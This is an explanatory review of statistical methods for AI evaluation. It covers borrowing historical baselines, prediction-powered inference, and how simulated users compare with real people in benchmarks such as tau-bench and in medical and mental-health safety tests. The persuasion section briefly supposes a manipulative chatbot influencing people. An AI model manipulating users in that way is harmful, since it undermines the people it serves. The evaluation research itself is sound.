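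*A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (Gordon and Schuler, 2025) presents a way to calculate the maximum bias in a hybrid trial. The calculation uses researchers' estimates of how much unrecorded information would improve their ability to predict outcomes and to tell trial patients from outside ones. In simulations, the true bias reliably fell within the calculated maximum. In a real trial, the maximum's accuracy depends on the researchers' judgment about what they failed to record.

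### Which criteria can an AI evaluation meet?

Some of these criteria are easier to meet in AI evaluation than in medicine. An evaluator can give two models identical tasks. If the old model is still available, the evaluator can also rerun it alongside the new one and won't need a historical control. The evaluator needs a stand-in when the developer has retired the old model, or when the outcome depends on what people do with it.

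If the developer has kept the raw transcripts, it can also have one grader score last year's and this year's answers, mixed together with the dates hidden, much as regulators recommend for old scans. A published failure rate without transcripts is much less useful, because nobody can check whether last year's grader judged harm by the same standard. How objective the grading is depends on the question. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a reply to someone in distress was harmful, but not about whether a program passed its tests.

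Logs record every conversation, so they resemble the individual data that regulators demand, but they usually contain little about the person. A developer may therefore be unable to match users by age, skill or reason for asking.

Evaluators can also plan the comparison in advance, but this takes more discipline than in medicine. Running a model against another baseline may take minutes, so an evaluator can easily try ten and report the most flattering. Old benchmark scores are often public, which makes it hard to choose a baseline without knowing the result. The FDA's request for a list of every source considered would work equally well for AI evaluations, as would ICH E10's suggestion that a new treatment should beat the best of several control groups.

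Stable tools are much harder to guarantee. Suppose a 2022 study measured how well novices did a task with a search engine but no chatbot. Today the same search engine may show an AI-written answer above the links. New volunteers could follow the old instructions exactly and still have help that the 2022 group lacked, so that group would not meet Pocock's requirement that both control groups receive the same treatment.

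The population also changes. Early users of a chatbot may be unusually interested in technology, and later ones less so. People who stay also learn how to get better answers, and a developer's records probably won't capture that growing experience.

The hardest condition to meet is that the outcome without the intervention be predictable. Doctors can study an untreated disease for decades, whereas the success rate of people working "without AI" may change within a year as their other tools improve. The condition is easiest to meet for tasks that people almost never complete unaided. If none of 200 novices could write a particular program in a day, their true success rate was probably below about 1.5%. If 60% then succeed with a chatbot, a modest error in the baseline would barely change the estimated effect. An evaluator would still have to check that the task remained nearly impossible with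 today's ordinary tools.

AI developers also often lack the usual justification for not randomising. A provider can easily assign conversations to two models at random, so a drug regulator would probably ask why it hadn't. Not randomising can still be justified in some cases, for example if it would be unethical to withhold a promising safeguard from suicidal users, or if the harm is so rare that a randomised comparison would take too long.

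### Which direction of error is more dangerous?

Drug regulators mainly fear approving a drug that doesn't work, so they worry more about a baseline that makes untreated patients look too ill, which exaggerates the drug's benefit, than one that makes them look too well. ICH E10 therefore advises a conservative estimate of how the control group would have done. Rejecting a useful drug also harms patients, particularly those with no other treatment, but regulators generally put the burden of proof on the company.

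A cautious drug regulator assumes that patients would do fairly well without the drug. The same caution suits a test of an AI safeguard, but a cautious evaluator measuring how much risk an AI system adds should assume that people would do fairly badly without the AI. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a dangerous task with a chatbot and 20% can without one, so the true uplift is 10 points. A borrowed baseline of 28% would reduce the measured uplift to 2 points and might lead a developer to release the model without enough protection. A baseline of 12% would raise it to 18 points, which could lead to needless restrictions but is less likely to let a dangerous model through.

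Testing a claim that a model adds little or no risk is like running a non-inferiority trial in medicine, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA recommends against using external controls in non-inferiority trials. An ordinary trial can find an effect large enough to outweigh an error in the baseline, but that isn't possible when the aim is to show that the difference is small.

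For example, a developer might decide in advance that an uplift below 10 points is tolerable. In its study, 22% of 400 people succeed with the chatbot, compared with 20% of 400 people in an earlier study without it. The measured uplift is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 8, so the model passes because the whole interval is below 10. If the true baseline today is 17%, the interval extends to almost 11 points and the model fails. That 3-point error in the baseline is smaller than the average error in the childhood cancer trials.

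## How can a few real observations correct a simulated or borrowed baseline?

If a 3-point error in the baseline can turn a fail into a pass, evaluators need a way to measure that error. A few real observations made under the baseline condition may be enough. Evaluators can combine these with outside data, giving the outside data less weight. They can also use a simulation to make a randomised comparison more precise, or estimate the simulation's average error and correct for it. These methods differ most in what happens when the outside data or the simulation is badly wrong.

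### Borrowing at reduced weight

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 20 people to attempt a task without AI, and 6 succeed (30%). In an earlier study, 50 of 100 people succeeded without AI (50%). The new group is too small to give a precise baseline, but the earlier group may have been more skilled or had more time.

A power prior lets the old data count for less than the new. It is a Bayesian method based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results at each possible success rate θ. The evaluator raises the old data's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

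posterior(θ) ∝ L(new data | θ) × L(old data | θ)ᵃ × p(θ).

Here p(θ) is what the evaluator believed about θ before seeing either study, and the posterior is the updated belief. With yes-or-no outcomes, the power simply multiplies the old counts by a, as *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows. If p(θ) contains almost no information, the estimated success rate is

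(6 + 50a) / (20 + 100a).

At a = 0 the evaluator ignores the old study and gets 30%. At a = 0.2 the 100 old participants count as 20, of whom 10 succeeded, so the estimate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. At a = 1 the old participants count fully, and the estimate is 56 out of 120, or 47%. If 60% of people succeed with AI, the measured uplift is 30, 20 or 13 points, depending only on a.

Full weight is safe only if the two groups are exchangeable. A lower weight limits the damage if they aren't, but doesn't prevent it. At a = 0.2 half of the weight comes from the old study, so half of any true difference between the groups ends up in the baseline. In return, the extra data reduce the error due to chance. The table combines both kinds of error into a typical (root-mean-square) error, assuming that the true success rate today is 30%:

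| True rate in the old study's population | Error at a = 0 | Error at a = 0.2 | Error at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 35% | 10.2 points | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 10.2 points | 11.5 points | 17.3 points |

Borrowing makes the baseline much more accurate when there is little or no drift, but with 20 points of drift, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the old study. However, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

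### Letting the data choose the weight

Dynamic borrowing weights the old controls by how well they agree with the new ones. In the simplest version, called test-then-pool, the evaluator tests whether the two groups differ significantly, pools them if they don't, and otherwise discards the old data. If the counts are 6 out of 20 in the new controls and 50 out of 100 in the old ones, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10. With the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator would pool the groups and use 47% as the baseline. With a 20% threshold, which some statisticians prefer for this purpose, the evaluator would discard the old data and use 30%.

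Small samples often fail to reveal a conflict between the borrowed baseline and the new one. If the true rates are 30% and 50%, a test at the 5% level with these group sizes will detect the difference less than 40% of the time. It will detect a 10-point gap only about one time in eight. With 200 new participants instead of 20, it would detect the 20-point gap about 92% of the time, but the new group alone would then be accurate to about 3 points, so the evaluator would have little need for the borrowed data.

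Moderate conflicts therefore distort the baseline most, because they are large enough to matter but the test often misses them. With 20 new and 100 old participants, test-then-pool shifts the baseline by an average of about 5.5 points when the true gap is 10 points and about 7 points when it is 20. When the gap is 40 points, the test nearly always detects it, and the average shift is only about 1 point.

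More gradual methods treat the weight a as unknown and estimate it from the data. But two studies provide only one comparison for estimating it, however many people took part in each. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example in which two studies had almost identical results. The method still gave the old study less than full weight, and perfect agreement with unlimited data would have left that weight practically unchanged. Another approach mixes the prior based on old data with a vague one, in case the two studies conflict. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes the result more robust, but that the mixture doesn't adapt to the data unless the researcher also adjusts its proportions.

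Researchers can also select individual cases from the outside data. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a model to the trial's own controls and measure how much adding each outside case would change it. They keep the cases that change it least, up to the number that minimises the estimated total error. They mention old user logs as a possible supplement to small online experiments, which is close to what an AI developer might want. But if most of the outside cases differ from the trial's controls, the method can borrow very few unless the researcher first estimates the difference and corrects the outside outcomes.

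### What borrowing does to false positives

Researchers can test these methods by inventing a population, simulating thousands of trials of a useless treatment, and counting how often the analysis finds a benefit, with a usual target of 5%. *Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (Kotecha, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for 12 scenarios, typically with a trial of 100 patients and three outside datasets of 25 patients each. Borrowing worked well when the outside patients matched the trial's. In one such scenario, a random-effects model, which estimates how much baselines vary between studies, detected a real benefit 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the trial alone.

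False-positive rates were higher when the studies differed. Test-then-pool reached 12% in one scenario. Weighting outside patients by propensity score reached 13% when an unrecorded trait affected the outcome and the mix of patients varied. The random-effects model stayed below 6% in 11 scenarios, but rose to 9% when the studies' baselines had a lopsided distribution that the model didn't allow for.

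Later simulations showed the same trade-off in other designs. In *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026), unrestricted borrowing severely inflated the false-positive rate, while capping the amount of old information kept the rate only slightly above 5% and preserved some of the gain in power. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) simulated current controls with success rates 1.25 or 1.5 times as high as those of the old controls. Borrowing then produced too many false positives, and mixing in a vague prior solved the problem only where the old studies varied a lot.

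Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, examined whether the benefits of borrowing justify the extra false positives. They borrowed whole treatment effects, mostly from trials in adults to trials in children, and compared each method with an ordinary analysis with the same false-positive rate. The differences in power were usually small, so most of the apparent gain in power came from accepting more false positives. Borrowing did make the estimates more accurate when the effects in adults and children agreed.

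Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, conclude that borrowing typically can't increase power if the false-positive rate must stay strictly below its limit. A strict limit has to hold for every possible true baseline, including those that the old data misrepresent. The test must therefore require stronger evidence to cover these cases, which cancels the gain. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) therefore proposes that researchers decide in advance how much inflation they will tolerate.

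An evaluator looking for dangerous uplift also needs to simulate how often the analysis misses a real effect. In the example above, borrowing at full weight could hide more than half of a 30-point uplift.

Whichever weighting method researchers use, they still have to judge whether the old study is relevant. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* advises them to use dynamic borrowing only if they can rule out large differences between studies beforehand, or to choose a method that works well across a wide range of differences. Weighting also can't undo the bias from choosing old studies by their results. In an example from *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, three past trials have success rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the 25% trial lowers the borrowed average from 20% to 17.5%, and the bias is harder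 to see because the remaining trials agree more closely.

### Using a simulation as a covariate

In Kotecha and colleagues' comparison, one method, a fixed-effects model, kept its false-positive rate near 5% in every scenario, but it was no better than the trial alone at detecting a real benefit. The model gives each study its own baseline and borrows only information about how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes.

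Prognostic adjustment uses outside data in a similarly cautious way. Researchers train a model on old data, or prompt a language model, to predict how each participant in a new randomised trial would do without the intervention. They make the predictions from information recorded before the trial assigns anyone to a group. The estimated effect is then

(Y_T − Y_C) − λ(W_T − W_C),

where Y_T and Y_C are the average real outcomes in the treated and control groups, W_T and W_C are the average predictions, and λ determines how much the predictions count. Researchers usually estimate λ by regression.

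Suppose 60% of people succeed with AI and 50% without it, and the model predicted that 46% of the AI group and 42% of the control group would succeed unaided. The AI group was apparently a little stronger to begin with, by 4 points. With λ = 1, the adjusted uplift is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

If every prediction were 20 points too high, the group averages would be 66% and 62%, but the difference would still be 4 points and the adjusted uplift would still be 6. Even predictions unrelated to the outcome wouldn't bias the result, because random assignment gives both groups the same average prediction apart from chance. The regression would set λ close to zero, and the evaluator would gain almost nothing from using those predictions.

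The estimate therefore stays valid even if the model is bad, but it is less precise than it would be with a good one. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is r, adjustment can reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of about r². A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, which is like recruiting a third more participants, but a correlation of 0.2 removes only 4%. Zhu and colleagues note that adjusting for an irrelevant prediction in a small trial can make the estimate slightly less precise. Gordon and Schuler describe the typical gains as relatively small compared with those from pooling.

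The guarantee holds only if the intervention cannot influence the predictions. If the model were also given each participant's conversation with the AI, its predictions could include some of the AI's effect, and the adjustment would then subtract that part. With this precaution, even poor simulations of people can be useful. The simulated twins in the default-choice experiments gave biased estimates of the effects when they replaced the participants, but using them as covariates could do little harm.

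### Replacing the control group with digital twins

Using the predictions in place of a control group is riskier. The estimated effect is then Y_T − W_T, which in the example is 60 − 46 = 14 points. The model predicted a 42% success rate for the real control group, but 50% succeeded, so its predictions there were 8 points too low. Subtracting those 8 points from 14 gives 6, the same estimate as before. Without the control group, nobody would have noticed the error. If the model had instead predicted 66% for the AI group, the AI would have appeared to reduce success by 6 points.

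Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) argue for this design in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*. They work for Unlearn.AI, a company that sells digital twins, but they clearly state what the design requires. The outside data must include patients similar to those in the trial, the treatment must be well defined, and researchers must have recorded every characteristic that both affects the outcome and differs between the trial and the outside data. They say this last condition may be the strongest assumption.

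They also warn against simply subtracting the predictions. Machine-learning models are often designed to make predictions more stable by allowing a little bias, which can carry over into the estimated effect. They recommend "doubly robust" estimators, which combine the outcome model with propensity scores and give a sound estimate in large samples if either of the two is correct. Like propensity scores alone, these estimators can't correct for unrecorded traits.

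### Measuring the simulation's error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses real cases to estimate the simulation's average error. The evaluator simulates many cases and also observes the real outcome for a few of them. The corrected estimate is

average simulated outcome over all cases + average (real − simulated) outcome over the paired cases.

For example, an evaluator might take the opening messages of 20,000 users, simulate the rest of each conversation with a chatbot, and find a harmful answer in 12% of the simulated conversations. The evaluator then picks 200 of these users at random and observes their real conversations. The chatbot gives a harmful answer in 18% of the real conversations and 13% of their simulated versions. The simulation is 5 points too low for these 200 users, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 12 + 5 = 17%.

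The evaluator could have used the 18% and ignored the simulation. But the simulated rate was 13% for these 200 users and 12% for everyone, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, and PPI corrects for this. How much precision it adds depends on whether the simulation fails in the same conversations as the real chatbot:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
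| 200 real conversations alone | 18% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI, with 20 of the harmful conversations in common | 17% | ±4.6 points |
| PPI, with 5 in common, about what chance would produce | 17% | ±7.0 points |

With 20 in common, the simulation adds as much precision as about 70 extra real conversations, but with 5 it makes the estimate less precise. A newer version, PPI++, avoids this problem by weighting the simulation by λ, much as prognostic adjustment does. In large samples, its estimate is at least as precise as one from the real data alone.

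Correction is worthwhile even when a model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. When researchers used these labels in a regression without correcting them, the estimate was off by about 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The model's errors were related to the variables under study, so they didn't average out.

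### Why the real cases must be a random sample

PPI assumes that the average error on the paired cases is the same as in the whole target population, apart from chance. Suppose the simulation is 2 percentage points too low for the 80% of conversations that are ordinary and 17 points too low for the 20% that involve a crisis. The average error is then 5 points, so a random sample would, on average, correct the simulated 12% to the true 17%. If only users with ordinary conversations agree to take part, the evaluator measures an error of 2 points and reports 14%. If half of the sampled conversations involve a crisis, the evaluator measures an error of 9.5 points and reports 21.5%.

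Evaluators can deliberately sample more crisis conversations if they know each case's probability of selection and weight the cases accordingly. Volunteer samples are harder to correct because nobody knows those probabilities. Hullman and colleagues describe a doubly robust method for such convenience samples, but it requires a correct model of either who took part or how they behaved.

A correction measured in one population may help in another. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. He measured the models' average error on each answer option in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The typical error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while corrections taken from unrelated questions increased it to 24.6. The matched correction therefore removed about a third of the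 error without using any real answers from the five countries. The remaining 12.9 points is still far too much error for most safety claims.

Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, all six models shared 58% of the variance in the errors, so they could agree closely and still be wrong. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries. The typical error was still 16.6 points in those comparisons, compared with 19.9 for single countries.

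The evaluator must also avoid adjusting the simulator to fit the paired cases. If someone rewrites the simulated users' instructions until the simulation matches the real rate of 18% on the 200 paired conversations, the measured error will be zero, but the simulation may still be several points too low on the other 19,800. A fresh random sample would reveal this error.

### Results in surveys, robotics and AI safety

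*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this kind of correction to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a random sample with a model's predictions. In tests with language models, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reduced the bias in simulated survey results to 5% or less using as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey.

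Gains in precision have been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The resulting estimate was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. They expect better models to help, but people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

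The clearest test on an AI system comes from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) evaluated programs that control a robot arm to pick up and put down objects. They paired 60 real evaluations with simulated versions and added hundreds more simulations. For one program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they limited the second program to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations didn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

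The robot study also shows how hard random sampling can be in practice. The real objects came from a set of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated ones came from a separate digital library. The correction is therefore valid only if the simulator's average error is the same for both collections. The researchers used two collections because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists.

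*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies PPI to certifying that a language model is safe, using a small random sample with trusted safety labels and a larger one labelled only by an automated judge. PPI corrects the judge's grading errors here, but it would not correct for simulated users who behave unlike real ones. To correct for both, an evaluator would need trusted grades of real conversations.

Rare harms are the hardest case. If one real conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The evaluator then can't distinguish a simulator that reproduces the harm at the right rate from one that never produces it.

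## Do simulated users give the same results as real ones?

Several research teams have run the same test with both simulated users and real people. The simulated users usually made the AI system look better than it was. The size of the error depended on the task, the people and the model playing the user, so no single adjustment would correct it.

### A simulated customer

Tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests AI agents that handle customer service for an online shop and an airline. In each of its 165 tasks, a language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The instructions may also describe the customer's personality, for example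 as detail-oriented and wanting to settle everything at once.

The customer and the agent take turns writing messages until the customer ends the conversation. The agent can look up and change orders in a database, but it must follow the company's rules. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent gave the customer all the information the task required.

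The test runs without people, so it is easy to repeat, but the result depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the 115 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen the tasks during training, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more realistic. An evaluator who changed the customer model between testing an old agent and a new one could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

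### The same tasks with people

Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of the tasks to people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o again as the agent. They had chosen the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%.

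The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Across the six levels of success with simulated customers, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points.

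Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance doesn't explain the gap on the 60% tasks. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shopping tasks, so reruns should on average have moved up towards that figure, not down to 39%. But each level had only 15 simulated conversations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

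The agent also did better with some groups of people than with others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
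| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was significant with all ages included, after the researchers adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points, although the second group had only 22 people of that age. Race and dialect went together in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects. The standard simulated customer produces one success rate for everyone, so it would miss the difference. Giving the model an Indian name and home city brought its results closer to those of Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya made the match worse.

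Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the US on all 165 tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The messages themselves suggest why:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
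|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggested a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed only those. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three messages, compared with the participant's eight. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and offered the agent something else to do.

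Language models also rated the agent more favorably than people did. For the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than participants' by 18% of the scale for overall performance and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed tau-bench's automatic check, so that check can't replace their ratings either.

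Part of the gap may come from the experiments, because the participants were acting out a stranger's request and could misread it or forget a detail that a genuine customer would know. That would make people look like more difficult customers than they are. But Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an automated judge rated the participant's effort as reasonable, and real companies also have to serve careless customers.

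### Why simulated users are so easy to help

A simulated user is usually a language model that was trained to be a helpful assistant and then instructed to play a user. In a summary of their research for Google, *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi and Goldman therefore find it unsurprising that these models are bad at playing easily frustrated people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for the long, polite messages in its study of maths tutoring, where basic simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people.

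The test setup makes the problem worse because the model playing the user has its full instructions available whenever it writes a message, and writing a long message takes it no effort. A real user may forget a symptom or an order number, not realise that it matters, or not bother to type it.

The same tendency appears outside customer service. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, including mental health, and had simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on written instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves. The extra information leaves a chatbot with less to ask about or guess.

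Telling a model to play a more difficult user doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The average gap between simulated and real success rates widened from 18 to 29 points. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users either, except within the GPT family.

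### Simulators built from real conversations

A model can learn some things from real conversations that it can't learn from instructions. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and an AI assistant that recommended clothes. The researchers secretly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread requests and went off on tangents. They then built three simulated shoppers. The first had only written instructions, the second also received the most similar real conversations as examples before each message, and the third was trained on the real conversations.

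In the most demanding test, the researchers built simulated shoppers using only real conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad assistant. These shoppers became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, much as people had. The simulated shopper given only written instructions stayed polite and patient, although its instructions told it to quit "if you feel overly annoyed".

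All three were still easy to recognise. A trained classifier could tell simulated conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy. A simulator could still be useful, because a much simpler program reached 92% from word choice, and odd wording may have little effect on how well an assistant does its job.

Liu and colleagues also found that real data helped. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real users on most of their measures, though it had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. But UserLM did badly in a tau-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, where it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that specialised models like UserLM struggle to follow complicated instructions. Training on real messages may therefore make a simulated user sound more like a person but make it worse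 at pursuing the right goal.

Predicting what a particular person will do next is harder still. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Models given only written instructions predicted the shopper's next action correctly 11.86% of the time, and a small model trained on real sessions reached 17.26%. This is a strict test because two real shoppers in the same situation might also act differently, so a simulator could fail it and still be right about shoppers on average.

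### Can simulated users rank AI systems?

An evaluator who only needs to know which of two assistants is better can tolerate error from simulated customers if it affects both assistants equally. The two tau-bench studies can't show whether it does, because each tested people with only one agent.

In the clothes-shopping study, people reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (average scores of 0.16 and 0.06). A simulated shopper who stays patient with both is less realistic with the bad assistant, so comparing the two this way will tend to understate how much worse the bad one is.

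The best evidence in favour comes from Dou and colleagues. They had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rate each assistant. They then repeated the tasks with simulated users and had GPT-4o do the rating. To compare the results, they averaged the ratings within 27 groups, each combining one assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document, and measured how similarly people and simulated users ranked the groups:

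| Rank correlation with people's ratings (1 = same order) | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with basic instructions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated users with a profile of a real person | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o rating the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The profiles described traits such as message length and how the person gave feedback. Simulated users with these profiles were almost as accurate in tutoring as the automated rater was with real conversations. They lost more accuracy in writing, where people bring more of their own ideas and preferences.

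These correlations may overstate how well simulated users match real ones. Hard maths problems could lower every assistant's ratings, which would make the rankings agree even if the simulated users couldn't tell the assistants apart. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two weak ones, so much of the agreement could come from recognising those two. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles from the real conversations, so the profiles may have revealed something about how those conversations went. An evaluator testing a new assistant would have no real conversations with it. Simulated users can probably tell a weak assistant from a good one, but this study doesn't show that they can rank several good ones correctly.

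### Medical advice, persuasion and mental health

Few studies compare simulated and real users on questions of safety. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In this study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search. The researchers then repeated the AI conditions with a language model in place of the participants.

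| | People using AI | Simulated patients using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

For naming conditions, the error was large enough to reverse the conclusion. People using AI did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. That puts the control group's success rate below half, so comparing simulated patients with this real control group would have made AI seem to help by at least 12 percentage points.

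The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Across scenarios, simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success, and the relationship for choosing care was weak. Simulated patients' choices also varied much less than real participants' choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of AI model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

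The transcripts help explain why real people did worse. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Across the study, the AI mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. A test with an articulate and attentive patient would miss both problems. The AI models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, so the study provides little evidence about how people use a chatbot when they are frightened or in pain.

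A safety test that uses cooperative simulated users would greatly exaggerate a manipulative chatbot's influence on real people. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested whether chatbots could encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. On one measure of sustainable consumption, real people's average score rose by 0.017, while the scores of two kinds of AI participant rose by 0.139 and 0.246, about 8 and 14 times as much. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that changing the simulated target changed which AI persuaders seemed most effective, so rankings based on simulated users may also be unreliable.

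In mental health, researchers often use simulated users but have mostly checked them by asking clinicians whether they seem realistic. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, clinicians generally found the simulated users highly realistic. Its successor, *VERA-MH* (2026), warns against concluding much from such ratings, because clinicians may be comparing the conversations with therapy sessions, and people tend to be more direct with chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of nine chatbots, acknowledges that its simulated users are not calibrated to real patients. *SimAI* (2026) says its safety findings depend on how valid its simulated patients are.

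Without a comparison with real people, evaluators can't tell whether simulated users overstate or understate a chatbot's failures. A simulated user who describes a crisis clearly and accepts help may hide failures. One scripted to repeatedly seek approval for a dangerous plan may provoke more failures than typical users would. Some harms may also build up over weeks of use, and tests of single conversations can't detect them.

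### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are easiest to justify ethically in situations where there is the least evidence about their accuracy. Researchers can't responsibly give an untested chatbot to suicidal people to find out how often it fails. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) instead used simulated suicide crises to test companion chatbots already on the market, without involving real users or needing the companies' cooperation.

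Simulated users are also far cheaper. In Dou and colleagues' study, a tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents with a profile-based simulated student and $5.33 with a person. The researchers could then test 18 assistants on the same tasks with the same simulated users. A new human study would have needed new participants, who might have differed from the first group.

Simulation allows comparisons that are impossible with real people, who can't have the same conversation twice. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems, runs a conversation up to a chosen point and then continues it in several versions, each with a different reply from the simulated teenager. The versions are identical up to that point, so any difference between them comes from the new reply or from random variation in the models.

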